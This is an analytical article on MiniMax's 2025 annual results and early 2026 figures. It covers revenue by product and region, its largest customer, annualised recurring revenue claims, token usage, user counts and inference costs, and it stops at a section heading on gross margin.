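# MiniMax's 2025 annual results: revenue up 159%, and two measures of the loss

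## MiniMax and the results of March 2026

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company based in Shanghai. It develops models that generate text, video, speech and music, and earns money from them through its own consumer apps and a paid service that developers and companies can build on. On 2 March 2026 it published its results for 2025, its first annual results since its shares began trading in Hong Kong that January. Revenue was $79.0 million, up 158.9% from 2024.

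MiniMax lost $1.87 billion in 2025 under international accounting standards (IFRS). The widely quoted loss of about $250 million is an adjusted figure that leaves out certain expenses. Nearly all of the difference is a non-cash charge on shares that investors held before the listing. The charge grew as the company's valuation rose. MiniMax (2026) gave only the adjusted figure in the highlights of its results announcement and reported the $1.87 billion further down, in the income statement.

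### The company and its products

The parent company, MiniMax Group Inc., was registered in the Cayman Islands on 30 June 2021, and research subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing followed that November, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025*. AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026) gives the founding year as 2022, which is later than all three registrations. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. Yan previously spent more than six years at SenseTime, another Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, and became a vice president there. MiniMax's president, Yun Yeyi, also came from SenseTime. Yan and Yun hold a special class of shares with ten votes per share on most matters, so they keep control of the company. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025, 264 of them under 30.

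Hailuo AI, MiniMax's best-known creative product, generates video from a written description. Talkie and Xingye are apps in which people chat with AI characters. MiniMax Agent carries out multi-step tasks for users, such as writing software or doing office work. MiniMax Audio, which the company listed among its main products in its share offering prospectus, produces speech and music. The company calls all of these AI-native products. Developers and companies pay to use the models in their own software through the Open Platform. In the opening pages of the annual report, MiniMax also counts the Open Platform as part of its "AI-native product portfolio", but the revenue table puts it on a separate line with other enterprise services.

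MiniMax's products run on several families of models. The main language model at the time of the results was M2.5, released in February 2026 as the successor to M2 and M2.1. Hailuo 2.3 generated video, Speech 2.6 generated speech, and M2-her ran the character chat in Talkie and Xingye. Yan told analysts on the results call that the next generation, M3 and Hailuo 3, was in development.

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, and training sets those numbers by running huge quantities of text, images or sound through the system. This takes a great deal of computing power, which the developer pays for before the model has earned anything. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a user's question or make a video. Each answer costs little, but the total grows with use. The company's name refers to this cost. *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026) reports that Yan told a British investment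 trust's podcast that "Mini" stands for the lowest possible cost of inference and "Max" for the highest possible intelligence.

MiniMax records training costs as research and development, and the cost of inference for customers as part of the cost of providing the service.

Developers of language models measure and bill usage in tokens, small units of text that are often only part of a word. MiniMax wrote that M2.5 can run for an hour at 100 tokens a second for one dollar. That is 360,000 tokens, or about $2.78 per million. MiniMax wants to become a "platform company", whose value it defines as "intelligence density" multiplied by the number of tokens the company can process. It gives no unit for intelligence density, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a value.

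MiniMax's shares began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 9 January 2026. The offer price was HK$165 ($21.17) a share, the top of a range that started at HK$151. Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026) named Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund among the company's backers. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) reported that the price more than doubled on the first day.

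MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's listing rules, which is for specialist technology businesses. Under that chapter, a company counts as "commercial" once its yearly revenue reaches HK$250 million, about $32 million at the exchange rate when MiniMax listed. MiniMax's revenue was slightly below that threshold in 2024 and well above it in 2025.

### The headline figures

MiniMax reports in US dollars, and its financial year is the calendar year. These are the main figures from the annual report:

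| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 | +158.9% |
| Gross profit | 3.7 | 20.1 | +437.2% |
| Research and development | 189.0 | 252.8 | +33.8% |
| Adjusted net loss | 244.2 | 250.9 | +2.7% |
| Reported loss | 465.2 | 1,871.6 | +302.3% |
| Cash balance, 31 December | 880.6 | 1,050.3 | +19.3% |

Revenue measures what a company has earned by delivering its service during the year, which can differ from what customers have paid. If someone buys a year's subscription in December, the company counts one month of the payment as that year's revenue and records the rest as a liability, because it still owes the service. MiniMax's liability for undelivered service was $7.5 million at the end of 2025, up from $1.6 million a year earlier.

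Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. In 2025 that cost was $59.0 million, which left a gross profit of $20.1 million. In 2023, the first year MiniMax had any revenue, gross profit was negative because the direct cost exceeded revenue by $0.9 million.

A company has to cover its other expenses, such as research, advertising and administration, from gross profit or from money it has from elsewhere. If those expenses exceed its gross profit plus side income such as interest, the shortfall is its net loss. MiniMax's research and development alone cost more than twelve times its gross profit, so the company had no prospect of a profit in 2025 on any measure. It had no income tax to pay, so its loss is the same before and after tax.

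The adjusted net loss is the reported loss without share-based pay, listing expenses, and the charge on investors' shares. IFRS does not define this measure, and MiniMax cautioned that other companies may calculate similarly named figures differently. The adjusted loss was slightly larger in 2025 than in 2024, while the reported loss quadrupled.

A company can also make a loss and still end the year with more money. MiniMax's cash balance, the company's own total of cash, deposits and financial investments, rose by about $170 million during 2025 because investors put in more than the business used. The balance does not include the proceeds of the January share offering, which came after the year ended.

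MiniMax had no revenue in 2022, $3.5 million in 2023, $30.5 million in 2024 and $79.0 million in 2025. Revenue grew almost ninefold in 2024 and about 2.6-fold in 2025. The growth rate fell sharply, as one would expect after so small a start, but the dollar increase was larger in 2025, at $48.5 million against $27.1 million in 2024. Growth then picked up again. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports revenue of $116.6 million for those six months, more than in all the previous years together.

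Analysts' average forecast for 2025 revenue was $71.4 million, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* and Zhu's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. Actual revenue was about 11% higher. Neither article names the analysts or whoever averaged their estimates, so it is hard to tell how reliable the comparison is. The forecast implied growth of 134%, so analysts already expected revenue to more than double.

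### What the auditor checked

The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the 2025 financial statements and signed its report on 2 March 2026, the day MiniMax published the results. In its opinion, the statements give a "true and fair view" of the company's finances under IFRS. An audit provides "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, partly because auditors test samples instead of checking every transaction.

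Ernst & Young gave particular attention to research and development because it was the second-largest expense in the accounts and absorbs most of the company's operating money. Its staff inspected the researchers' employment contracts and payroll records, and the contracts and bills for rented computing power. They also asked MiniMax's main cloud providers to confirm amounts directly, so the figure is based partly on evidence from outside the company.

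The audit opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes, on pages 101 to 170 of the annual report. Ernst & Young read the preceding hundred pages, where MiniMax describes its business, for material inconsistencies with the accounts and had nothing to report, but it expressed no assurance about them. Those pages contain the company's counts of 236 million users and 214,000 enterprise customers and developers, its statement that daily token use of the M2 models grew more than sixfold between December 2025 and February 2026, and claims about how the models rank against competitors.

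The adjusted net loss and the cash balance also appear in that unaudited part, but they are easier to verify than the user counts because a reader can largely recalculate them from audited numbers. The cash balance is the sum of several lines on the balance sheet. The two largest adjustments to the loss, the charge on investors' shares and share-based pay, are in the audited cash flow statement. From 2027 a new standard, IFRS 18, will require companies to disclose performance measures they define themselves in a note to the accounts, which should bring figures like the adjusted net loss within the audit.

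Most of the business claims cannot be checked this way, and at least one is inconsistent as written. MiniMax priced M2.5 at a dollar an hour, then concluded that $10,000 would keep four AI agents (programs that work through tasks on their own) running for a year. Four agents running non-stop for a year work 35,040 hours, which would cost $35,040 at that price. The $10,000 would be enough only if an hour cost about 29 cents. MiniMax may have assumed a slower output speed for the second figure, but it did not state one.

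## Where the revenue came from

MiniMax divides its revenue into two lines, one for its AI-native products and one for the Open Platform together with other enterprise services. MiniMax also divides the same total by where its customers are:

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native products | 21.8 | 53.1 | 31.3 | +143.4% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 8.7 | 26.0 | 17.2 | +197.8% |
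| Mainland China | 9.2 | 21.4 | 12.2 | +131.9% |
| Rest of the world | 21.3 | 57.7 | 36.4 | +170.6% |
| Total revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 | 48.5 | +158.9% |

Platform revenue grew 198% from $8.7 million, while app revenue grew 143% from $21.8 million. Because the apps started from a larger base, they still supplied about 64% of the increase. The platform's share of revenue rose only from 28.6% to 32.8%.

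The company attributed the apps' growth to more engaged users, a greater willingness to pay, and wider paid use of products such as Hailuo AI. For the platform, it cited "a notable increase in paying customers". It did not quantify any of these reasons. In its annual accounts, MiniMax reports as a single business segment and gives no revenue for individual products.

### The products behind the two lines

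MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of its draft prospectus, gives a more detailed revenue breakdown for the first nine months of 2025. The company published the draft on 21 December 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (2025). A "top-up" here is a purchase of credits inside an app.

| $ million | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
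| Talkie and Xingye: advertising | 14.6 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Talkie and Xingye: subscriptions | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Talkie and Xingye: top-ups | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Hailuo AI: subscriptions | 1.8 | – | 14.1 |
| Hailuo AI: top-ups | 0.5 | – | 3.3 |
| MiniMax Agent | – | – | 0.8 |
| MiniMax Audio | – | – | 1.1 |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 8.7 | 5.9 | 15.4 |
| Total revenue | 30.5 | 19.5 | 53.4 |

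Advertising in Talkie and Xingye was MiniMax's largest source of revenue in 2024, bringing in 48% of the company's total and three quarters of what those two apps earned. In the first nine months of 2025, advertising fell to 21% of total revenue, although advertising revenue grew 13% from the same months of 2024.

Hailuo AI, the company's video product, had no revenue until the last quarter of 2024. In the first nine months of 2025 it brought in $17.5 million, four fifths of it from subscriptions. The company's total revenue rose by $34.0 million from the same months of 2024, and Hailuo AI accounted for 51% of that rise. The platform accounted for 28%, Talkie and Xingye for 15%, and the agent and audio products for 5%.

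Subscription revenue from Talkie and Xingye more than doubled, so they relied less on advertisers and more on their own users. Advertising still made up 60% of their revenue.

MiniMax does not split the platform line in the same way, but it says that most customers pay to use its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For the "other enterprise services", MiniMax mainly either reserves computing power for a single customer, so that the models respond at a predictable speed, or licenses a model for the customer to run on its own systems.

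Nearly all of the platform's early revenue came from China. Sales to customers abroad rose from $0.1 million in the first nine months of 2024 to $7.8 million in the same months of 2025, when they made up about half of platform revenue. Platform sales in mainland China grew by only about 30% over that period, so foreign customers accounted for roughly four fifths of the platform's growth.

Subtracting the platform's $7.8 million from all revenue outside mainland China leaves an estimate of about $31 million for the apps, or 82% of their revenue for the nine months. The apps therefore depended more on foreign customers than the platform did.

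### When a sale counts as revenue

MiniMax collects money in several ways, and its accounting policy for each has different timing for recording revenue. App subscribers pay in advance and cannot get a refund, but MiniMax records the fee as revenue evenly over the membership period.

Credits follow a different rule. Users buy them in advance and exchange them for virtual items inside an app. If an item is used up at once, MiniMax records the revenue when it is used. If someone buys $20 of credits in December and uses $5 of them by the end of the year, MiniMax records $5 as revenue for that year and carries the other $15 forward as a liability.

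MiniMax spreads the revenue from virtual items that last over the average time it expects paying users to remain active, so the revenue it reports each month depends on that estimate. An item sold for $12 adds $2 a month to revenue if the estimate is six months, and $1 a month if it is twelve.

MiniMax earns advertising revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement. Some of this revenue comes through a mediation platform, which offers an app's advertising space to several buyers.

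MiniMax records Open Platform revenue as customers use tokens, and bills them according to each month's usage. Its other enterprise services have a fixed price, which it typically records as revenue when the customer accepts the service. The full price of a licence can therefore be added to revenue on a single day, even if the customer uses the model for years.

IFRS requires a company to divide its revenue between services it delivers over time and services it delivers at a point in time. In 2025 MiniMax booked $31.9 million from services delivered over time, 40% of the total, and $47.2 million from services delivered at a point in time. The over-time amount was 6.6 times the 2024 figure of $4.8 million, which was 16% of that year's revenue.

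The *Accountant's Report* attached to the draft prospectus puts over-time revenue at $23,115,000 for the first nine months of 2025, which is exactly the sum of revenue from all subscriptions and from top-ups in Talkie and Xingye. Purchases in those two character-chat apps must therefore count as revenue gradually, while credits in Hailuo AI and the other apps count when people use them.

The same calculation does not work for 2024. Subscriptions alone came to $5.8 million that year, $1 million more than the revenue MiniMax reported as earned over time. The figures agree to within $29,000 if the company counted all of Hailuo AI's 2024 revenue, including subscriptions, as earned at a point in time. MiniMax does not explain the difference in either revenue note.

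If Hailuo AI's 2024 subscriptions were counted as over-time revenue, in line with the nine-month pattern, over-time revenue for 2024 would rise to about $6.6 million, and the increase in 2025 would be 4.8-fold. Total revenue for 2024 would not change. Revenue shifted towards subscriptions under either classification, but the published split overstates the shift.

### Mainland China and the rest of the world

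Customers outside mainland China accounted for 73.0% of revenue in 2025, up from 69.8% in 2024, and for three quarters of the year's increase. Hong Kong counts as outside the mainland. MiniMax assigns app sales to a country by the user's billing address, and Open Platform sales by the customer's country of incorporation, so a Chinese business that buys through a company registered in Singapore would count as a Singaporean customer.

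The draft prospectus separates three countries from the rest:

| $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Share, Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.8 | 9.2 | 14.4 | 26.9% |
| Singapore | 0.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 24.3% |
| United States | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.9 | 20.4% |
| All others | 0.1 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 28.4% |

In the first nine months of 2025, revenue from the United States was 3.8 times its level in the same months of 2024, and revenue from "others" was seven times its 2024 level. The "others" category covers 221 jurisdictions. MiniMax lists Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom first, but doesn't give amounts for them.

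MiniMax's revenue from Singapore rose from $1,000 in 2023 to $11.5 million in 2024, making a country of about six million people its largest market. App users there could hardly have spent that much, since MiniMax's subscriptions and top-ups worldwide came to $7.2 million that year. The revenue probably came from a single large customer.

### Customer A

Companies that report under IFRS must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue. MiniMax lists one, "Customer A", which accounted for $9.4 million in 2024 and $9.9 million in 2025. The earlier *Accountant's Report* calls the same customer "Customer C" and gives the same 2024 amount, to the thousand. "Customer A" in that report is a different business, which provided $1.3 million in 2023.

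Customer A made up 30.9% of revenue in 2024 and 12.5% in 2025. Its own spending grew by less than 5%, so it held back the company's overall growth rate. Taking it out of both years shows by how much:

- 2024: $30.5 million − $9.4 million = $21.1 million
- 2025: $79.0 million − $9.9 million = $69.2 million

Revenue from everyone else grew by about 228%, compared with 159% for the company as a whole.

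Neither document identifies Customer A. MiniMax's revenue from Customer A in 2024, $9.4 million, was more than the platform line earned that year, so at least part of it came through the apps. The accounts describe the apps' business customers as advertisers. The amount was also more than MiniMax earned that year in mainland China, in the United States, or in all the "other" countries together, so if all of it belongs to one country, that country must be Singapore.

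Customer A is probably an advertising intermediary with a company in Singapore, paying for advertisements shown to Talkie users elsewhere, though this is an inference. MiniMax counts businesses under common control as one customer, so the revenue from Customer A could be spread over several countries.

If the inference is right, the geographical split for 2024 is less informative about users than it appears. Without Customer A, the share of revenue from outside mainland China rose from 56% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, which would be a much larger shift abroad than the published change from 69.8% to 73.0%.

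The five largest customers' share of revenue also fell, from 60.5% in 2023 to 44.1% in 2024 and 21.7% in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax. Excluding Customer A, the top five brought in about $4 million in 2024 and slightly less in the first nine months of 2025, so their share fell mainly because the rest of the business grew.

Customer A spent $2.0 million in the last quarter of 2025, down from $2.9 million a year earlier. These figures are the annual amounts minus the nine-month amounts. Losing this customer would have removed almost a third of revenue in 2024, but about 8% in the last quarter of 2025.

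### From one half-year to the next

MiniMax's results for the first half of 2026 compare that period with the first half of 2025. They do not give the second half of 2025, but subtraction does. Revenue was $79.0 million for the whole of 2025 and $30.4 million for the first six months, which leaves $48.6 million for the last six. The same method works for each line:

| $ million | H1 2025 | H2 2025 | H1 2026 | H2 2025 on H1 2025 | H1 2026 on H2 2025 |
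|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-native products | 21.2 | 31.9 | 42.6 | +50% | +34% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 | +82% | +341% |
| Mainland China | 8.6 | 12.8 | 45.7 | +49% | +257% |
| Rest of the world | 21.9 | 35.8 | 70.8 | +64% | +98% |
| Total revenue | 30.4 | 48.6 | 116.6 | +60% | +140% |

Ernst & Young audited the full-year 2025 figures but not those for either first half. It reviewed the figures for the first half of 2026, which is a more limited check than an audit. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half, so any error in the first half would cause an equal and opposite error in the second.

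The platform overtook the apps in the first half of 2026, when its share of revenue rose to 63.4%, from 34% in the preceding six months. It accounted for 84% of the increase in revenue between the two periods. The apps kept growing, but more slowly than before.

MiniMax reports that its platform revenue in the first half of 2026 was 703% higher than in the first half of 2025. Most of that increase came in 2026. Platform revenue in the second half of 2025 was 1.8 times that of the first half, and in the first half of 2026 it was 4.4 times that of the previous six months. An investor reading the annual results in March 2026 would have seen that consumer apps earned two thirds of the company's revenue in 2025. By then, the company was already two months into the half-year in which that stopped being true.

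The nine-month figures can be used to split the second half of 2025 into quarters. App revenue fell about 10%, from $16.8 million in the third quarter to $15.1 million in the fourth. Platform revenue more than made up for this, rising from $6.2 million to $10.5 million. The annual report does not mention the fall in app revenue, and a comparison of full years cannot show it.

The weakness was in revenue earned over time, mostly from subscriptions, which fell from $10.9 million to $8.7 million. Advertising revenue rose slightly, as did revenue from credits, which MiniMax counts when customers use them. US film studios had sued over Hailuo AI that September, but nothing in the figures links the suit to the fall. The liability for undelivered service grew from $4.7 million at the end of September to $7.5 million at the end of December, so customers were still paying in advance. App revenue then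 recovered to an average of $21.3 million a quarter in the first half of 2026.

MiniMax gave three reasons for the platform's growth in 2026: more paying users and enterprise customers, a larger volume of API calls, and rapid adoption of its Token Plan. The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* links the company's growth to surging demand for cheaper models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. This is consistent with the platform's growth in 2026, since customers there pay by volume and can most easily compare prices. But MiniMax also released new models during the same months, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from price and how much from better models.

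The announcement does not give the terms of the Token Plan, so the split between point-in-time and over-time revenue is hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax recognized $82.5 million at a point in time, or 71% of revenue, and $34.1 million over time. If all platform revenue was recognized at a point in time, as the policies for 2025 imply, then combined revenue from advertising and app credits fell from $12.2 million in the second half of 2025 to $8.5 million. If customers pay for the Token Plan in advance and MiniMax spreads the fee like a subscription, some of the over-time revenue belongs to the platform, and the apps' advertising and credit revenue may not have fallen.

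The share of revenue from outside mainland China dropped to 60.8%, from 74% in the second half of 2025. Foreign revenue almost doubled in six months, but mainland revenue grew faster, to 3.6 times its previous level. Revenue rose by $35.0 million abroad and $32.9 million on the mainland.

MiniMax does not publish platform revenue by region for 2026, but the totals imply a minimum for each region. Revenue abroad was $70.8 million, and the apps earned $42.6 million worldwide. Even if all app revenue came from abroad, the platform earned $28.2 million there, more than it earned worldwide in 2025. In mainland China, total revenue rose by $32.9 million from one half-year to the next, while app revenue worldwide rose by $10.8 million. Unless app sales abroad fell, at least $22 million of the Chinese increase came from the platform. Both regions thus contributed substantially to the platform's growth,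 although spending by Chinese businesses and developers had grown slowly in the first nine months of 2025.

The change in customers also affected when the money arrived. App subscribers pay in advance, while businesses billed monthly pay afterwards. Unpaid customer bills rose from $10.7 million at the end of 2025 to $39.1 million at the end of June 2026, or from 22% to 34% of the preceding half-year's revenue. Advance payments also grew, taking the liability for undelivered service to $18.3 million.

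The half-year announcement does not break down revenue by product or disclose large customers, and it combines API use with licences and reserved computing power in one line. The $73.9 million could therefore come from many thousands of developers paying for tokens every month, or it could include a few large contracts that customers accepted before the end of June. Revenue from continuing use would recur in the next half-year, but revenue from a licence booked on acceptance would require a new sale.

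## Annualised revenue, tokens and user counts

On both of its 2026 results calls, MiniMax's management gave figures for annualised recurring revenue (ARR) that were far above the company's booked revenue. In March it told analysts that ARR had passed $150 million in February, KrASIA (2026) reported. In August Yan Junjie put ARR above $800 million, according to *MiniMax8月年度经常性收入超53亿元* (Liu, 2026). Booked revenue was $79.0 million for the whole of 2025 and $116.6 million for the first half of 2026.

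ARR is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Suppose a company earns $1 million in January and $1 million more each month, until it earns $12 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $78 million, but its ARR in December is twelve times $12 million, or $144 million. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because revenue grew during the year.

ARR comes from subscription software, where a customer with a yearly contract will almost certainly still be paying next month. Much of MiniMax's revenue doesn't come from such contracts. Developers who pay by the token can stop at any time, and advertising revenue depends on how much people use the apps. MiniMax's ARR therefore shows the current pace of sales, which will continue only if customers keep buying.

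### The company's formula

MiniMax left ARR out of both results announcements, so Ernst & Young has not checked it. Huang (2026), in *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？*, reports that management said on the August call that MiniMax calculates ARR by multiplying one week's figure by 52. 奇点湃 (2026), in *MiniMax 的中报魔术*, suspects the same formula but says it still needs confirming.

By that formula, an ARR of $800 million requires about $15.4 million of revenue in one week. Huang writes that the industry usually multiplies average monthly revenue by twelve, and warns that a promotion or product launch can inflate a single week's revenue.

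Growth alone makes little difference between the weekly and monthly methods. If revenue is rising by 30% a month, revenue in the last week of a month is about 10% above that month's weekly average. An unusual week makes a bigger difference. If revenue in one week of a four-week month is 25% higher than in each of the others, annualising that week raises ARR by 25%, while annualising the whole month raises it by about 6%.

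August 2026 was likely to include an unusual week. MiniMax released its new video model, H3, on 31 July, and use of the paid online version then grew quickly, according to Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026).

The weekly figure could also count payments instead of booked revenue, and so include money for service that MiniMax has yet to deliver. This would probably not distort ARR much, because MiniMax's liability for undelivered service rose by $10.7 million in the first half of 2026, equal to 9% of revenue.

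### ARR against booked revenue

Management also said on the August call that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue. Applied to the half-year total of $116.6 million, that gives $41.4 million for the first quarter and $75.2 million for the second. The table sets those quarters beside the two ARR figures:

| $ million | Booked revenue | Per month | Scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
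| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 25.6 | 8.5 | 102 |
| ARR, February 2026 | – | over 12.5 | over 150 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 41.4 | 13.8 | 165 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 75.2 | 25.1 | 301 |
| ARR, August 2026 | – | over 66.7 | over 800 |

The February figure implied revenue of at least $12.5 million a month. MiniMax's results for that quarter support it, with revenue averaging $13.8 million a month.

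The evidence for the months in between is mixed. Jiemian's *MiniMax says enterprise client base has grown fivefold in six months* (2026) reports MiniMax's statement on 28 May that ARR had more than doubled in two months. Doubling from February's level would give about $300 million, which matches second-quarter revenue at an annual rate. Sacra (2026), a firm that researches private and newly listed companies, puts annualised revenue at $400 million as early as April. That is $33.3 million a month, so the quarter would have brought in at least $100 million if revenue did not fall in May or June. MiniMax booked 25% less than $100 million. Either Sacra's figure is too high or ARR was already ahead of booked revenue in the spring.

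An August ARR of $800 million would require much faster growth. It is 3.4 times the annualised revenue for the first half of 2026, which was $233 million, or $19.4 million a month. From the second quarter alone, monthly revenue would have to rise from $25.1 million in mid-May to $66.7 million in mid-August, or about 38% a month for three months. Between the first and second quarters it grew by about 22% a month. At that rate, ARR would have reached about $550 million in August, close to the $600 million that Huang said analysts expected.

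Such an acceleration is possible, as MiniMax released M3, its new language model, in June and H3 at the end of July. Caijing reported that business customers made up about 80% of ARR in August, so most of the growth would have to come from the platform. If that share corresponds to the platform line in the accounts, the platform was earning about $53 million a month in August, up from an average of $12.3 million in the first half, and the apps were earning about $13 million, up from $7.1 million.

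Alibaba is a MiniMax customer and owns about 11% of the company, so the stock exchange requires MiniMax to disclose and cap its dealings with the group. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) shows that Alibaba paid $0.34 million for API access in 2025 and $0.50 million in the first half of 2026. MiniMax asked shareholders to raise the 2026 cap from $0.65 million to $7.5 million, which would leave room for $7.0 million in the second half. The cap doesn't commit Alibaba to spend anything, but the request shows that MiniMax expected it to buy much more. Even at the new cap, Alibaba would supply only about 2% of the platform revenue that the August ARR implies.

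奇点湃 writes that management was confident of reaching $1 billion in ARR by the end of the year, which is a cautious target by comparison. Reaching it from $800 million requires growth of less than 6% a month from August to December. At 38% a month, MiniMax would have passed $1 billion in September. Management may have set an easy target or expected growth to slow abruptly after an exceptional summer.

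The full-year 2026 accounts, due by the end of March 2027, will test August's implied rate. Five months at that rate would bring in $333 million. If July was no better than the second-quarter average, revenue would be about $360 million for the second half and about $475 million for the year. Jain (2026), writing for S&P Global in April, forecast $219 million for the year, less than half as much. Second-half revenue well below $360 million would mean that sales fell after August or that the chosen week was not typical.

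### Why token use grows faster than revenue

MiniMax's reported token use has grown even faster than its ARR. Daily use of the M2 models rose more than sixfold between December 2025 and February 2026, and the company reported in March that use through its Coding Plan for programmers had grown more than tenfold. In August Yan said that the company's token use in July was 20 times that of January, or growth of about 65% a month.

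These multiples cannot be combined into one longer series, because their periods overlap and they differ in scope. The first covers a single family of models, which MiniMax launched only in the last quarter of 2025, so the December base was low. The second covers all of the company's token use. MiniMax gave no totals for either, but it wrote that M2 was the first Chinese model to pass 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models.

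MiniMax earned less per token in July than in January, because revenue cannot have kept up with the 20-fold increase in token use. If January's revenue was as low as the monthly average for the end of 2025, and July's was already as high as the August ARR implies, total revenue rose less than eightfold. Platform revenue, which is more closely tied to token use, rose about 15-fold on the same assumptions. These assumptions are generous, so the true multiples are probably lower.

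A price cut is the simplest way for token use to grow faster than revenue. If a company halves its price and customers use four times as much, revenue only doubles. MiniMax's list prices explain little of the gap, however. According to 奇点湃, the company doubled its API price when it launched M3, then returned to the previous model's price about a week later. Competitors may yet force the price lower. DeepSeek cut its prices again on 10 September, according to *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* (熵野, 2026).

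Flat-rate plans probably explain more. A subscriber on a fixed fee who uses ten times as many tokens, within the plan's limits, brings in no extra revenue. MiniMax's Token Plan starts at 49 yuan, about $7. Huang describes it as a low-priced subscription that accounts for much of the platform's volume, and estimates that 80% of that volume comes from business users.

Agents also add to the volume. Asking a chatbot a question sends one request to the model, but an agent given a task may send dozens because it plans, uses tools, checks the results and sometimes starts further agents. Each request usually has to include a record of the agent's earlier steps. If each of 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens to that record, the agent produces 20,000 tokens of new material, but the model reads 210,000 in total. Model developers often charge less for text the model has already processed, so the bill rises more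 slowly than the token count.

MiniMax's management said on the August call that demand from agents had grown faster than the number of users or messages. Huxiu's *不等超级应用了，MiniMax改卖Token* (2026) concludes that the company's growth now depends more on how often customers call its models than on how many customers it has. Token use therefore tracks demand for computing power fairly well, but it is a poor guide to revenue.

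### Cumulative, active and paying users

By the end of 2025, MiniMax had served a cumulative total of 236 million users and 214,000 enterprise customers and developers. Someone who tried Talkie once in 2023 and never came back is still counted among the 236 million, so the total cannot fall.

The draft prospectus, which covers the first nine months of 2025, also gave user counts. *MiniMax IPO Filing Deep Dive* (2025) summarises them as 212 million cumulative users and 27.6 million monthly active users (people who used a product in a given month), or about one in eight of the cumulative total.

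奇点湃 reports that less than 1% of users paid, and gives this figure directly after the cumulative user total. If the percentage refers to that total, MiniMax had fewer than 2.1 million paying users. The apps earned about $27 million from sources other than advertising in those nine months, so the average paying user would have spent at least $13. Including advertising, the apps earned about $1.40 per monthly active user over the same period, or about 15 cents a month.

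The cumulative user count is a poor indicator of sales. In the last quarter of 2025, MiniMax added about 24 million users to the total, while revenue from its apps fell by about 10%.

The company's later user counts are also cumulative, although news reports do not always make this clear. Jiemian wrote in May that MiniMax's "global user base" had reached around 300 million. In August the company said it had served a cumulative total of more than 300 million individuals, in a promotional text published as Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026).

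The number of enterprise customers and developers has grown much faster, from 214,000 at the end of 2025 to more than 1 million in late May and more than 2 million in August. This count includes both large companies with reserved computing power and students who have tried the API. Divided among 2 million customers, the platform's share of the August ARR is about $320 each a year, but a few heavy users could account for most of the revenue.

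Downloads of H3 are an even less direct measure of revenue. MiniMax published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so others can run it on their own computers. Caijing reported that people downloaded it more than 24 million times in just over three weeks and published more than 300 models derived from it. MiniMax hopes free distribution will bring H3 into more companies' software and lead some of them to pay for its service. A download by itself earns MiniMax nothing, and one developer can download the same model many times.

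## The cost of running the models, and the gross margin

In 2025 MiniMax spent $59.0 million, recorded in its accounts as cost of sales, to provide services that brought in $79.0 million.

Ordinary software costs much less to run than a language model. Once a company has written a word processor, another copy costs it almost nothing, because the customer's own computer does the work. A language model has to do new calculations for every token. MiniMax's M2 uses 9.8 billion of its stored numbers for each token and does roughly one multiplication and one addition per number, so a 500-token answer takes about 10 trillion operations.

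Those operations run on specialised chips in data centres, and MiniMax rents nearly all of that computing power. At the end of 2025, the equipment and office fittings it owned had a book value of only $1.6 million. That rose to $74.9 million by June 2026, but depreciation for the half-year was $2.3 million, so rent still made up nearly all of the cost of computing.

### What cost of sales contains

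MiniMax reported in its draft prospectus that cloud services for inference made up $38.0 million, or 92.7%, of its $41.0 million cost of sales in the first nine months of 2025. Commissions to outside distribution channels, such as app stores, came to $2.4 million. Staff costs made up almost all of the remaining $0.6 million.

The commissions equalled 8.8% of what app users paid for subscriptions and top-ups. App stores commonly keep 15 to 30% of a purchase, so many users probably paid through MiniMax's websites instead.

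Free users of the apps also add to the cost. The apps averaged 27.6 million monthly active users in those nine months, but only 1.8 million users paid at any point. MiniMax gives no separate figure for the cost of serving free users.

The cost of an answer also depends on how busy the rented machines are. Suppose a machine costs $3 an hour and can produce 3 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1 at full load and $2 at half load, because the rent stays the same. MiniMax wrote in the prospectus that it keeps its machines busy by reallocating computing power as needs change and by running training and inference on a unified system.

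### Why the margin doubled in 2025

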